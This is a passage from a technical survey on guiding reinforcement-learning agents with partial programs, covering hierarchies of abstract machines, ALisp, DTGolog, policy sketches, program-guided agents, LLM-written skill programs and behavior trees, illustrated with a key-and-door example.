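Another answer is active inference, a theory of behavior that began in neuroscience. It scores plans by their expected free energy, which favors actions that provide information as well as those that lead to preferred outcomes. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) also treats this planning as an inference problem, and *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) derives a message-passing algorithm for it.

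### Where inference becomes too costly

Nitti, Belle and De Raedt note in *Planning in Discrete and Continuous Markov Decision Processes by Probabilistic Programming* that extending a probabilistic language to express a Markov decision process is easy, but solving the process is hard. The most direct way to answer the key-and-door query is to run the program many times and discard every failed run. If there are five actions and only one sequence of 15 works, this takes about 30 billion runs per success, which is the same problem that sparse rewards cause in reinforcement learning.

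In a small, known world, the engine can instead pass probabilities backward from the goal, one step at a time. With 10,000 states, five actions and 40 steps, this takes only 2 million updates, each summing over the possible next states. Toussaint and Storkey tested their method on a maze of this size and needed fewer evaluations of the maze's transition probabilities than two standard planning algorithms. They attribute this to knowing the starting point, which let them skip irrelevant states, and note that the standard algorithms could do something similar. With exact inference, their method is effectively the same as policy iteration, one of those two algorithms.

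Like the efficient checks on reward machines, the backward pass depends on merging histories, so it isn't available for an opaque program.

Nested queries require even more computation, because the agent's choice depends on a simulation of its own later choices. With five actions and two outcomes for each, looking ten steps ahead takes about 10 billion inner calls. If the program stores the result for each state and number of remaining steps, it computes at most 100,000 results in a world with 10,000 states.

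That remedy helps much less when part of the world is hidden, because the agent must then plan for everything it might learn. Its best action depends on its beliefs, and the number of possible beliefs can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Evans and colleagues point out that this makes even bandit problems intractable, where the agent only has to choose repeatedly among actions with unknown payoffs. An agent that handled O'Donoghue's objection perfectly would have to solve a problem of this kind.

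## Partial programs that leave some choices to learning

A partial program describes an agent's behavior but leaves some decisions, called choice points, to be learned. The reward comes from the environment. In van de Meent and colleagues' road-network task, for example, the programmer wrote the depth-first search, and the agent had to learn only the order in which to try the roads.

### Hierarchies of abstract machines

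Parr and Russell (1997), in *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, build partial programs from finite automata that can call one another. In a hierarchy of abstract machines (HAM), each machine has up to four kinds of state:

- An action state performs an action in the environment.
- A call state runs another machine as a subroutine.
- A choice state offers several next machine states, and the learner picks one.
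- A stop state ends the machine and returns control to its caller.

After an action or a call, the next machine state depends on the current one and on features of the environment, such as whether there is a wall ahead. A simple machine might be "repeatedly choose right or down", which excludes every policy that goes up or left. A machine can also allow every action at every step, or leave nothing to learn.

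Parr and Russell's main example is a robot in a maze of hallways with obstacles. The top machine chooses one of four directions. A second-level machine then follows the hallway in that direction until it reaches an intersection or the end. At each obstacle, it chooses among four strategies, two that back away and two that follow the wall. Third-level machines carry out these strategies step by step. Following the wall is simple, but some obstacles have a hollow that traps the robot. Backing away works for every obstacle in this maze but can waste time. The programmer knows these tradeoffs in advance but leaves the robot to learn which strategy suits which place.

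### Deciding only at choice points

A HAM and its environment together form a Markov decision process whose states are pairs of an environment state and a machine state. Reward machines use similar pairs, but their automaton determines the reward instead of the actions. At an action state, the machine acts and the environment responds. At a choice state, the learner's decision changes only the machine state, takes no time and earns no reward. Parr and Russell proved that the best policy for this joint process is also the best policy that the HAM allows in the original environment.

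The joint process can have more states than the environment, but in most of them the machine allows only one action. Parr and Russell remove these states, which leaves a smaller problem defined only at the choice points, the pairs of environment state and machine state where the machine state is a choice state. One decision can now last many time steps, so the smaller problem is a semi-Markov decision process.

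Their learning algorithm, HAMQ-learning, works on the smaller problem without constructing it explicitly. It stores an estimate $Q(c, a)$ of the value of making choice $a$ at choice point $c$. When the agent reaches the next choice point $c'$, the algorithm makes the update

$$Q(c,a) \leftarrow Q(c,a) + \alpha\,\big[r_c + \beta_c \max_{a'} Q(c',a') - Q(c,a)\big],$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $r_c$ is the discounted reward since $c$, and $\beta_c$ is the product of the discount factors since then. Suppose that two intersections are 20 steps apart and the discount factor is 0.999. Then $\beta_c$ is about 0.98, and a single update carries value from one intersection to the other. Ordinary Q-learning moves value back one step per update, so it needs at least 20 updates to cover the same distance. With probability 1, HAMQ-learning converges to the best choices that the HAM allows, given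 suitable exploration and learning rates.

The maze had about 3,600 states. Each move went in the intended direction 80% of the time, and reaching the goal earned a reward of 5. Parr and Russell first solved the maze with policy iteration, a standard planning method, using a full model of the maze. Policy iteration took 4,544 seconds on the original maze and 185 seconds on the reduced problem. Constructing the reduced problem took another 866 seconds, so the HAM cut the total time by about three quarters.

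The gain was larger when the agent had to learn without a model. Q-learning needed 9 million iterations to reach the level that HAMQ-learning reached after 270,000, and after 20 million it still did worse than HAMQ-learning. Parr and Russell attribute the speedup to the knowledge in the HAM. For example, the robot didn't have to learn how to follow a wall because the HAM already included that behavior.

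### From machines to Lisp

A HAM needs a separate machine for each variation of a behavior, such as one for crossing a room northward and another for crossing it eastward. Andre and Russell (2000), in *Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, add features from ordinary programming languages, including parameters and memory variables. Their language also has interrupts, which suspend a subroutine to deal with something else, and aborts, which end it. With one interrupt, a robot can clean its camera lens whenever the lens gets dirty. In a HAM, the author would have to add that test after every state of every machine. (Behavior trees provide this kind of reactivity by re-evaluating the whole tree at every step.)

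Andre and Russell tested the language on a robot that delivers mail, patrols four places where extra rewards occasionally appear, and has to keep its battery charged and its lens clean. The program needed 9 machines, compared with 63 for an equivalent HAM. The environment had 38,400 states, but only 7,816 choice points remained in the reduced problem. The agent learned far faster than ordinary Q-learning and had to learn only 15,800 values instead of 307,200. An equivalent HAM would give the same speedup, so the advantage of the new language is that its programs are easier to write.

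Andre and Russell then moved these ideas into the programming language Lisp, which added recursion and complex data structures. The result is ALisp. In ALisp, the key-and-door task might look like this:

```lisp
(defun key-and-door ()
  (call K fetch (choose-arg '(key1 key2)))
  (call D nav (door-pos))
  (action O 'open)
  (call G nav (goal-pos)))

(defun fetch (key)
  (call F nav (key-pos key))
  (action P 'pick-up))

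(defun nav (place)
  (loop until (equal place (agent-pos))
    do (with-choice M (d (moves-off-lava))
         (action N d))))
```

The single capital letters are labels. The two choice points are `choose-arg`, where the agent picks a key, and `with-choice`, where it picks a direction. The program fixes everything else. The function `moves-off-lava`, which the programmer would also have to write, lists the directions that don't lead onto lava. If moves always succeed, this keeps the agent off lava without a penalty in the reward. If the agent can slip, the reward still has to discourage it from walking along the edge of the lava.

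### Splitting the value of a choice

At each choice point, an ALisp learner estimates the total reward that will follow from each option. Marthi, Russell and Andre (2012), in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, describe how ALisp divides this total into three parts:

$$Q = Q_r + Q_c + Q_e.$$

Here $Q_r$ is the reward while the agent carries out the chosen action or subroutine call, $Q_c$ is the reward from then until the current subroutine ends, and $Q_e$ is the reward after the subroutine returns.

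Suppose that every action costs 1 and reaching the goal is worth 100. The agent is 6 steps from key 2. After reaching it, the agent must pick it up, walk 8 steps to the door, open it and walk 12 steps to the goal. Two of its options in `nav` are:

| Next step | $Q_r$ | $Q_c$ | $Q_e$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| towards key 2 | −1 | −5 | 78 | 72 |
| away from key 2 | −1 | −7 | 78 | 70 |

$Q_e$ is the same in both rows because `nav` always ends with the agent at key 2 and everything else unchanged. The learner can ignore it here, since a term that is equal for all options doesn't affect which one is best. The other two parts depend only on the agent's position and destination. The learner can therefore choose a direction without considering whether the door is open or where the goal is, and it can reuse what it learns on the way to a key if the agent later has to walk to the same place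 for another reason.

The reduction can be large. Marthi and colleagues used a taxi world with a 6 × 6 grid and two passengers, which has 15,552 states but at most 36 × 36 = 1,296 combinations of position and destination.

This argument assumes undiscounted rewards, as in Marthi and colleagues' analysis. With discounting, a detour would also delay the reward of 100 at the goal, so $Q_e$ would differ between the two rows.

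### Hierarchical and recursive optimality

A policy is hierarchically optimal if no other policy consistent with the partial program has a higher expected return. It is recursively optimal if each subroutine performs its own task as well as possible, given the subroutines it calls, regardless of what happens after it returns. ALisp's learning algorithm is designed to learn hierarchically optimal policies. MAXQ, an older system from *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000), omits $Q_e$ and learns recursively optimal policies.

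Suppose key 1 is 5 steps from the start and 30 from the door, while key 2 is 10 steps from the start and 8 from the door. If the choice of key is moved inside `fetch`, a recursively optimal `fetch` takes key 1 because it is closer, and the agent walks 35 steps to reach the door. A hierarchically optimal agent takes key 2 and walks 18 steps.

In the ALisp program above, the top-level function chooses the key and also handles the walk to the door. The walk therefore counts towards $Q_c$, so even a recursively optimal agent takes key 2. An author can avoid some of these mistakes by placing a choice in a subroutine that also includes its consequences. MAXQ also lets the author assign a bonus or penalty to the states in which a subroutine can end, but the author has to guess those numbers.

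The same problem appeared in the taxi experiments. The subroutine for serving a passenger ends at the drop-off, so a recursively optimal taxi did not account for ending up far from the next passenger. It drove generous passengers to remote places too often.

### Learning where a subroutine ends

Unlike $Q_r$ and $Q_c$, $Q_e$ includes every later reward in the task, so it can depend on almost every variable. The learner can't always ignore it. For example, if the taxi has a fuel gauge, its route affects how much fuel is left when `nav` returns.

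Marthi and colleagues avoid learning $Q_e$ directly. A subroutine instead learns the probability $P_e$ of ending in each possible state, and its caller supplies the value $V$ of those states:

$$Q_e(\omega, u) = \sum_{\omega'} P_e(\omega' \mid \omega, u)\, V(\omega').$$

Here $\omega$ is the current joint state, $u$ is the choice, and $\omega'$ is a state in which the subroutine can end. In the version where `fetch` chooses the key, it always ends at the key it chose. The value of being there with the key is 57 for key 1 and 79 for key 2. Subtracting the reward lost by walking to the key and picking it up leaves 51 and 68, so the agent chooses key 2.

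The learner needs $P_e$ only for variables that the subroutine affects and that matter to the caller. A taxi driver who owns shares doesn't need to consider the stock market when choosing a street, even if share prices affect the driver's future income. Marthi and colleagues tested this with a traffic variable that sometimes triggered a toll but didn't depend on the taxi's choices. A learner that included traffic in $P_e$ had trouble learning which passenger to choose, while one that left it out learned as quickly as it would have without traffic.

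In another test, traffic changed at every time step, so a longer trip gave it more time to change. The learner treated how traffic changes over time separately from how long each trip takes, which also made learning much faster. But Marthi and colleagues found no exact way to keep $P_e$ compact when traffic also influences later decisions within the subroutine, such as when a driver plans to take a fast but dangerous mountain road only if traffic gets heavy before the turnoff.

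### Programs with several threads

A robot with two arms, or a player who controls a whole army, has to make several decisions at once. *Concurrent Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Marthi, Russell and colleagues, 2005) extends ALisp with threads, so each arm or soldier can run its own part of the partial program. This is difficult because there can be so many joint choices. Ten soldiers with five options each have $5^{10}$ combinations, or almost ten million. The paper presents algorithms for learning and acting that can remain efficient even when the number of joint choices is exponential, and applies them to a complex computer game. The repository *programmable-reinforcement-learning* contains code for both ALisp and concurrent ALisp.

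### Choices whose values need no learning

In the ALisp program, the agent picks a key and then immediately picks a direction. Between the two choices, the environment doesn't change and the agent earns no reward. The value of choosing key 2 must therefore equal the value of the best first step towards key 2, which is 68 in the example. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines by Leveraging Internal Transitions* (Bai and Russell, 2017) uses this equality to avoid learning the value of choosing a key separately.

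The HAMQ-INT algorithm keeps a clock that advances only when the agent acts in the environment. If the clock shows the same time at two consecutive choice points, the algorithm has found an internal transition. It stores the transition as a rule, along with the results of any tests on the environment that the program ran between the two points. The rule applies in every state where these tests have the same results, even if the agent has never visited that state. From then on, the algorithm calculates the value of the first choice from the values of the second.

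In a taxi task, with results averaged over 400 runs, HAMQ-INT clearly beat HAMQ-learning, which beat MAXQ early in training. The HAM had an advantage over MAXQ because it specified that the taxi must drive to the passenger before attempting a pickup, while MAXQ had to learn this order.

Bai and Russell also tested the algorithm on RoboCup Keepaway, a simulated soccer exercise in which three players try to keep the ball from two opponents. Each keeper ran a copy of the same HAM, which left open whether to pass or hold the ball, which teammate to pass to, and where to move without the ball. When one keeper reached a choice point, the others waited, and keepers who reached choice points at the same time chose jointly. HAMQ-INT performed best. HAMQ-learning took about 15 hours of training to overtake the strongest method that didn't use a HAM. That method had a hand-written routine for moving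 into open space, a skill the HAM agents had to learn. The opponents followed a fixed strategy, so the experiment doesn't show how the keepers would do against opponents who adapt.

### DTGolog and the office robot

If the programmer can supply a model of the environment, a computer can work out the open choices by planning, without trial and error. *Decision-Theoretic, High-level Agent Programming in the Situation Calculus* (Boutilier, Reiter and colleagues, 2000) does this with DTGolog, an extension of the robot programming language Golog. Golog is based on the situation calculus, a logic for describing how actions change the world. Because DTGolog doesn't learn, the programmer must specify the rewards and the probability of each outcome of an action.

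Its main operators are:

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `a ; b` | do a, then b |
| `c?` | continue only if c is true |
| `a \| b` | do either a or b |
| `π(x: S) a(x)` | pick an x from the finite set S, then do a(x) |

The language also has `if`, `while` and procedures. With suitable procedures, the key-and-door program is `π(k: {key1, key2}) fetch(k) ; open_door ; go_to_goal`.

The interpreter works through the program recursively, up to a limited number of steps. For each part of the program, it returns a policy, the policy's expected reward and the probability of completing the program:

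1. If the next action has a certain outcome, the interpreter adds the current reward to the value of the rest of the program.
2. If the outcome is uncertain, it evaluates the rest of the program for each outcome and weights the results by their probabilities. The policy then includes a sensing action, so that the robot can find out what happened and continue accordingly.
3. If an action is impossible or a test fails, that branch stops with a success probability of zero.
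4. At a choice, it evaluates every option and keeps the best one.

The option most likely to complete the program may not have the highest expected reward. Boutilier and colleagues' interpreter rejects an option that is certain to fail if another has any chance of success. Otherwise, it compares only expected rewards, so it treats a 1% chance of completing the program the same as a 99% chance.

Boutilier and colleagues tested DTGolog on a robot that delivered mail and coffee in their office building. Each delivery earned a reward that fell over time and reached zero at a deadline, and people weren't always in their offices. Under the program, the robot repeatedly chose someone with mail whom it had not yet tried, then delivered that person's mail. The program specified each delivery in full, so the robot had to decide only whom to visit next.

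Suppose Ray's mail is worth 20 if the robot visits him first and 10 if it visits him second, while Craig's is worth 12 or 9, and Craig is in his office 90% of the time. If Ray is in 80% of the time, visiting him first has an expected reward of 24.1, compared with 18.8 for visiting Craig first. If Ray is in only 20% of the time, the values are 12.1 and 12.8, so the robot should start with Craig. Boutilier and colleagues saw the same kind of switch when they changed such a probability in the model, without having to rewrite the program.

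| People | Planning time | Chance of completing the program |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 1 second | 94% |
| 4 | about 9 seconds | 93% |
| 5 | about 6 minutes | 88% |

Without the program, the same search could look only seven steps ahead in about a minute, which was barely enough to plan a delivery to one person. The five-person task required about 30 steps, and a standard formulation of it has more than 2.7 billion states. Even with the program, planning took about 40 times as long for five people as for four, so planning for six would probably take hours. The interpreter searches a tree of possible futures and doesn't merge those that lead to the same situation. Boutilier and colleagues were working on adding more efficient planning methods.

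Later work added learning to Golog for cases where the probabilities are unknown. Finzi and Lukasiewicz showed how an agent can learn the best choices in a Golog program through reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for Golog Programs* (Beck and Lakemeyer) extended this approach so that the agent updates its value estimates only at choice points, as in HAMQ-learning. *Reinforcement Learning for Golog Programs with First-Order State-Abstraction* (Beck and Lakemeyer, 2011) keeps the number of states manageable by using logical formulas that each describe a group of states.

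### When the program is wrong

A partial program can exclude the best policy, and no amount of training will then find it. If some layouts of the key-and-door world have a gap in the wall, an agent running the ALisp program above will still fetch a key and open the door. The convergence theorems only guarantee the best policy that the program allows. Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge that their mail program has this problem. The robot serves one person at a time, so it never takes mail to two neighboring offices on the same trip.

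They reply that a restricted policy may be good enough, especially if the unrestricted problem is too hard to solve. Parr and Russell's maze experiment supports this. Unrestricted Q-learning could have found the best possible policy, but after 20 million iterations it still did worse than an agent limited by the HAM. The argument is weaker where training takes little time or compute, because an unrestricted learner can eventually overtake a restricted one.

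Programmers can also leave more choices open. Andre and Russell wrote their first mail-robot program on the assumption that the robot should patrol whenever it had no mail to deliver. Under their rewards, though, it was better to wait in the mail room. The agent managed this by using its navigation subroutine, which left the route open, to stay where it was instead of going to the next patrol point. When Andre and Russell tightened the program to prevent this, the agent patrolled as intended but received less reward.

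Andre and Russell suggest a debugging cycle: the designer examines what the agent has learned and adjusts the program. The designer could test a suspicious line by replacing it with a choice between that line and some alternatives, then training the agent again. If the agent reliably earns more reward, the original line ruled out better behavior. If it doesn't, the line may be harmless, or the agent may not have trained for long enough. A program that allows every action at every step rules out nothing, but it gives the agent no help in learning.

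Dietterich offers a partial remedy that doesn't require changing the program. After training, a MAXQ agent can use its learned values to choose again from the top of the hierarchy at every step, so it can abandon a subroutine halfway. A taxi on its way to one passenger could then switch to another who had just appeared nearby. This can improve on the learned policy, but the agent still relies on values it learned while following the hierarchy.

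Software can also construct the machines. *Automatic formation of the structure of abstract machines in hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2018) describes a method that groups similar states into clusters and generates many small candidate machines. It tries each candidate on one cluster, while a standard machine that allows every action controls the agent elsewhere. No person has to write the machines, but the agent needs extra experience to train with many candidates, which offsets some of the savings from a good hand-written machine.

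A 2025 survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, *Discovering Temporal Structure*, describes HAMs and Andre and Russell's extension as early forms of programmatic policies. In more recent versions, a program in a domain-specific language typically guides lower-level agents. Policy sketches provide much less guidance, giving only the order of the subtasks. Language models can now write and revise such programs. In *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax* (2026), a language model proposes edits to programs that play the survival game Craftax, and the system evaluates each edit by comparing how runs continue. The result is a fixed program that runs without the language model and turns a goal, written in a given goal language, into a program for pursuing it. This kind of search can correct a wrong line that a HAM learner would have to accept.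 But HAMQ-learning's convergence theorem assumes a fixed program, so it doesn't guarantee that the search will find the right edit.

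## Policy sketches and agents that follow a given program

An ALisp programmer writes out most of a behavior and marks the choice points that the agent must learn. Andreas, Klein and Levine (2016), in *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches*, give the agent only a list of names for each task. The sketch for making sticks is "get wood, use workbench", and the one for making planks is "get wood, use toolshed". The agent gets no definition of wood or of a workbench. It knows only that both tasks begin with the same subtask, so it uses the same policy for it in both. (Policy sketches have no connection with reward sketches, where the missing parts are numbers.)

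### What a name comes to mean

Each name $b$ has its own neural network $\pi_b$. At every step, the network picks either an ordinary action or a STOP action, which hands control to the next network in the sketch. No network earns a reward for finishing its subtask. In most of the experiments, the environment gives a reward only when the whole task is complete, and the networks have to learn when to stop from that reward.

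A name therefore comes to mean whatever helps the agent in the tasks where it occurs. In the crafting game used in the experiments, the sketch for fetching a gem ends with "use axe", so the network for that name has to learn both to break through the stone and to pick up the gem. If two names always occurred together, the first network could stop immediately and the second could learn to do both steps. Sharing names across tasks makes this less likely. For example, "use toolshed" follows "get wood" in one task and "get grass" in another, and its network isn't given the task, so it can't easily learn to collect the right material itself.

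A policy sketch helps an agent find behavior that earns reward, but it contains no test for success, so each task also needs a separate reward.

### One critic per task

After each batch of $D$ steps, the learner updates the parameters $\theta_b$ of each network:

$$\theta_b \leftarrow \theta_b + \frac{\alpha}{D}\sum_i \nabla \log \pi_b(a_i \mid s_i)\,\big(q_i - c_\tau(s_i)\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $q_i$ is the discounted reward that followed action $a_i$, and $c_\tau(s_i)$ is the reward the learner expected from state $s_i$ in task $\tau$. An action becomes more likely if the run went better than expected and less likely if it went worse. Each task has its own function $c_\tau$, called a critic.

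Suppose runs that start with "get wood" earn 0.9 on average in the plank task and 0.1 in the gem task. A single critic for both tasks would predict about 0.5. Every action in the plank task would then seem better than predicted and every action in the gem task worse, however well the agent collected the wood. These errors cancel on average, but they make learning slow and noisy. With constant critics that ignored both the task and the state, the agent reached less than half the performance of the full method after 3 million episodes.

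The learner also controls which tasks the agent practices. It begins with the tasks that have the shortest sketches and allows those with longer ones once the average reward on every current task exceeds 0.8. It chooses each allowed task with probability proportional to 1 minus its average reward, so it picks a task with an average of 0.1 three times as often as one with an average of 0.7.

### Crafting, mazes and a walking robot

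Andreas and colleagues tested the method in three environments. In the crafting game, the agent collects materials and combines them at workshops, and some of the ten tasks require a tool to reach the final item. In the maze, the agent walks through a series of rooms, and some doors need a key. The maze sketches list only directions, such as "left, down", so the network for "left" must also learn to fetch a key when the door on the left is locked. In the third environment, a simulated four-legged robot must follow a winding path along a cliff without falling off, and it also earns small rewards for progress.

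Agents with sketches learned faster and earned more than all the comparison methods in all three environments. One of these methods was a neural-network version of learning with hierarchies of abstract machines. In the crafting game, the completion rates were:

| Method | All ten tasks | Two new tasks, with sketches | Two new tasks, without sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network per name | 89% | 77% | 76% |
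| One network that reads the sketch | 49% | 1% | – |
| One network per task | 44% | – | 1% |
| Option–critic, which finds its own subtasks | 47% | – | 42% |

The second row had the same sketches as the first, so most of the benefit comes from sharing networks between tasks. For the new tasks with sketches, the agent ran its trained networks in the given order. Without sketches, it had to learn which network to run next, which is much easier than learning every movement.

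One of the two new tasks, making an axe, was a weak test because its sketch is identical to the first four names in the sketch for fetching a gem, which the agent had already practiced. The other task, making a bed, required a new combination. The paper gives only the combined success rate for the two tasks, so the rate for new combinations may be lower than 77%.

### Programs with conditions and loops

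A policy sketch is a fixed sequence, so it can't make the next subtask depend on the situation. Sun, Wu and Lim (2020), in *Program Guided Agent*, give the agent a complete program with conditions and loops:

```python
def run():
    if is_there[River]:
        mine(Wood)
        build_bridge()
    while env[Gold] > 0:
        mine(Gold)
```

Unlike the names in a sketch, these subtasks have fixed meanings. Three parts work together to carry out the program:

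1. The interpreter parses the program into a tree and works through it line by line. It consists of ordinary hand-written rules and learns nothing.
2. When the interpreter reaches a condition, it sends the condition to the perception module, a neural network that looks at the current state and outputs yes or no. This network learns beforehand from examples with correct answers.
3. When the interpreter reaches a subtask, it passes a short code for that subtask to the policy, a single network that handles all of them.

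If there is a river, the interpreter passes `mine(Wood)` and then `build_bridge()` to the policy. It then tests for gold and repeats `mine(Gold)` until the test finds none. The policy is trained with reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 only when the agent completes the entire program. As with sketches, this reward comes from the environment, which must be able to check whether the agent has followed the program.

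### Programs compared with English

Sun and colleagues generated 4,500 random programs, 4,000 for training and 500 for testing, and had people translate them into English. They also generated 500 test programs that were about twice as long. Most comparison methods were neural networks that read the whole instruction and chose actions without an interpreter.

| Instruction | Method | Ordinary test programs | Longer programs |
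|---|---|---|---|
| English | LSTM | 54.9% | 32.4% |
| English | Transformer | 52.5% | 38.2% |
| Program | LSTM | 56.7% | 38.8% |
| Program | Transformer | 49.4% | 40.9% |
| Program | Tree-shaped network | 50.1% | 42.2% |
| Program | Interpreter, perception and policy | 94.0% | 91.8% |

Most of the gain comes from the interpreter. Networks that had to learn how to read the instructions did only slightly better with programs than with English on the longer tests, and the Transformer did better with English on the ordinary tests. The interpreter handles a program of any length correctly, so longer programs lead to more errors only by giving the perception module and the policy more opportunities to make mistakes. The comparison networks even received the correct answers to all the conditions, which the perception module had to work out.

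Some of the English instructions were ambiguous. One told the agent to place an iron and "repeat 4 times", followed by a condition for selling gold, and the repetition could apply to either part. Indentation in a program removes this ambiguity. But the comparison is weak evidence about present-day language models, because the networks were tiny and learned only from these tasks. A current model could translate the English into a program and leave the rest to the interpreter. The instructions were also translations of random programs, which are probably harder to express clearly in English than tasks people would want done.

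### Writing a new program as the map fills in

If an agent can see only part of the world, whoever writes its program has to provide for everything that might be in the rest. In *Program Synthesis Guided Reinforcement Learning for Partially Observed Environments*, Yang, Inala and colleagues (2021) avoid this by having software write a simple program and replace it as the agent sees more. The user writes only a goal for each task, such as "have at least one gem", and describes a set of components once for the whole environment. For "get wood", for example, the user specifies that the agent gains one wood and the area it is in loses one.

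The agent then repeats three steps:

1. A neural network guesses what the unseen parts of the map contain. It produces several guesses, three in the main experiments.
2. A solver searches for a sequence of components that reaches the goal in as many of the guessed worlds as possible.
3. The agent runs the sequence for a fixed number of steps, using a trained policy for each component.

If $\hat s_1, \dots, \hat s_m$ are the guessed worlds, the solver looks for the program

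$$p^* = \arg\max_p \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[p \text{ reaches the goal in } \hat s_j].$$

In one example, the agent has to find a gem, and every initial guess places one in the agent's own part of the map, so the first program is just "get gem". After 20 steps, the agent has seen more of the map but found no gem, and the new guesses place the gem behind a stone barrier. The solver then produces a six-component program: get wood, use the workbench, get iron, use the factory, use the axe, get the gem.

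In a crafting game with limited sight, this agent completed 70% of the test tasks, compared with 22% for networks trained without programs and 76% for an agent given a correct program from the start. When a simulated four-legged robot replaced the game character, the figures were 40%, 12% and 43%, in the same order. The agent's advantage over the networks trained without programs was smaller in a world of locked boxes, where the figures were 90%, 85% and 97%.

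The quality of the guesses affects how well the agent does. It completed only 42% of the crafting tasks when the solver assumed the most convenient world, and 48% when the guesses were random. But the guesses don't have to be completely right, because a program often depends on just a few features of the map. After 40 steps, the network predicted 85.5% of the individual features correctly, but the full set in only 4.8% of cases.

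The trained policies completed 93.8% of components. If failures are independent, a six-component program would succeed only about 68% of the time, which probably explains many of the failures that occur even when the program is correct.

### When the key is missing

Suppose the agent in the key-and-door world goes to key 1's location and finds no key there. Key 2 is still in the room.

The policy sketch might be "fetch key 1, open door, go to goal". It has no branch for a missing key, so the agent can adapt only through the network for the first step. If key 1 was sometimes missing during training, this network could learn to fetch key 2, since its reward depends on reaching the goal and its name doesn't tie it to a particular key. If key 1 was always there, the agent will probably search the empty spot or go to the door without a key.

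In a version of Sun and colleagues' language with keys and doors, an author can write:

```python
def run():
    if is_there[Key1]:
        fetch(Key1)
    else:
        fetch(Key2)
    open(Door)
    goto(Goal)
```

This works if the key is missing from the start and the agent can see the whole room, as it could in the experiments. But the program's author must anticipate the problem, and the interpreter tests the condition only once. If someone takes key 1 while the agent is walking towards it, the program doesn't switch to key 2, whereas a behavior tree could.

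Yang and colleagues' agent can recover from the missing key even if nobody foresaw the problem. Once the agent has seen the empty floor, its next guesses take this into account, and the solver can produce a program that uses key 2. The agent may lose up to 20 steps first, and the user must have described a component for fetching key 2. In the tests, only the agent's own actions changed the world, so the experiments don't show how well the method copes when someone else moves a key that the agent has already seen.

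### Language models that combine learned skills

In several recent systems, a language model writes the program. Many of these programs call hand-built routines, such as the motion planners in *CaP-X* (2026), but some call skills an agent has learned.

In *MaestroMotif*, Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to NetHack, a difficult dungeon game. People described five skills in English, such as finding a staircase down or trading with shopkeepers. A language model compared pairs of game situations to provide a reward for each skill, and wrote code to determine when each skill could start and stop. After the agent had learned the skills, the model wrote a Python program for each new task to choose which skill to run.

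Without further training, the agent reached an area called the Gnomish Mines in 46% of games. An agent trained specifically for this task with rewards from a language model succeeded in 9%, and one trained with the true task reward and the game score succeeded in 3%. On three tasks with several stages, the programs succeeded 7–25% of the time, while the other methods that took instructions in English never did. However, people who knew the game well chose the skills, and a program can only produce behavior that its skills allow.

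A language model can also be wrong about what a skill requires. In *SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a language model describes each skill's requirements and effects, and a planner puts the skills in order. When the agent first succeeds at a new skill, the model uses a record of what happened to correct its description. In a simple version of the survival game Craftax, the model initially planned to collect 19 wood, 11 stone and 3 iron before looking for a diamond, although 9, 5 and 1 were enough. With corrections, the agent found a diamond in 88% of games, compared with 67% without them and 47% for the best method that didn't use skills. That method may have done worse partly because it was rewarded for every achievement in the game, not just those that lead to a diamond.

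The corrections made a bigger difference when Zabounidis and colleagues changed the rules. When an iron pickaxe required two pieces of iron instead of one, the success rate fell to 5% without corrections but stayed at 86% with them. Because the agent focused on necessary skills, it did not learn to fight monsters along the way, and in the full game it reached the dungeon in only 58% of games, compared with 77–97% for the other methods.

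Programs can also help a robot recover from failure. *RoboDuo* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses two neural networks that learned from demonstrations and turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. A generated program first has one network attempt the whole task. If a learned check finds the task incomplete, the program has the other network do the steps one by one, with up to three attempts at each. On a set of long simulated tasks, this raised one network's success rate from 87.4% to 91.6% and another's from 93.6% to 96.2%. On a real robot that arranged fruit, success rose from 36.7% to 53.3%. Some of the gain may come simply from the extra attempts.

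Retrying helps if the robot has dropped the key, but not if the key is gone. In *VLCP* (2026), a language model rewrites the robot's control code every few steps, so the system can change its approach during an attempt. Like Yang and colleagues' agent, such a robot could switch to key 2 without anyone having written a branch for it in advance.

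## Behavior trees as task specifications

A behavior tree is a program that controls an agent and rechecks its conditions at every step. It can therefore redirect the agent to key 2 if someone takes key 1 while the agent is on its way there, which a program in Sun and colleagues' language cannot do. Game developers invented behavior trees to control computer-game characters, and roboticists later adopted them.

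### How a behavior tree runs

Colledanchise and Ögren (2017), in *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI*, give the standard definition. At regular intervals, the root of the tree sends out a signal called a tick, which travels down towards the leaves. A leaf that receives the tick either tests a condition or works on an action. It returns success, failure or, if an action is still under way, running. The inner nodes determine which leaves the tick reaches:

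- A sequence node ticks its children in order and stops at the first one that returns failure or running. It succeeds only if all of them succeed.
- A fallback node ticks its children in order and stops at the first one that returns success or running. It fails only if all of them fail.
- A parallel node ticks all its children and succeeds if at least $M$ of them succeed, where the author chooses $M$.

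A tree for the key-and-door task might look like this, with the first child of each node at the top:

```
sequence
├── fallback
│   ├── door open?
│   └── sequence
│       ├── fallback
│       │   ├── holding a key?
│       │   ├── fetch key 1
│       │   └── fetch key 2
│       └── go to the door and open it
└── go to the goal
```

The leaves with question marks are conditions and the others are actions. The actions themselves have to keep the agent off the lava. Suppose the agent drops the key on its way to the door:

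| Situation | Door open? | Holding a key? | Action that runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | no | no | fetch key 1 |
| agent has key 1 | no | yes | go to the door and open it |
| key 1 falls to the floor | no | no | fetch key 1 |
| agent has key 1 again | no | yes | go to the door and open it |
| door is open | yes | not tested | go to the goal |

The tree handles dropped keys without a separate rule, because the test that sends the agent to fetch a key at the start also sends it back if it drops the key. If someone has taken key 1, "fetch key 1" returns failure and the tick moves on to "fetch key 2". If the agent drops the key after opening the door, it continues to the goal, because the tick no longer reaches the test for a key.

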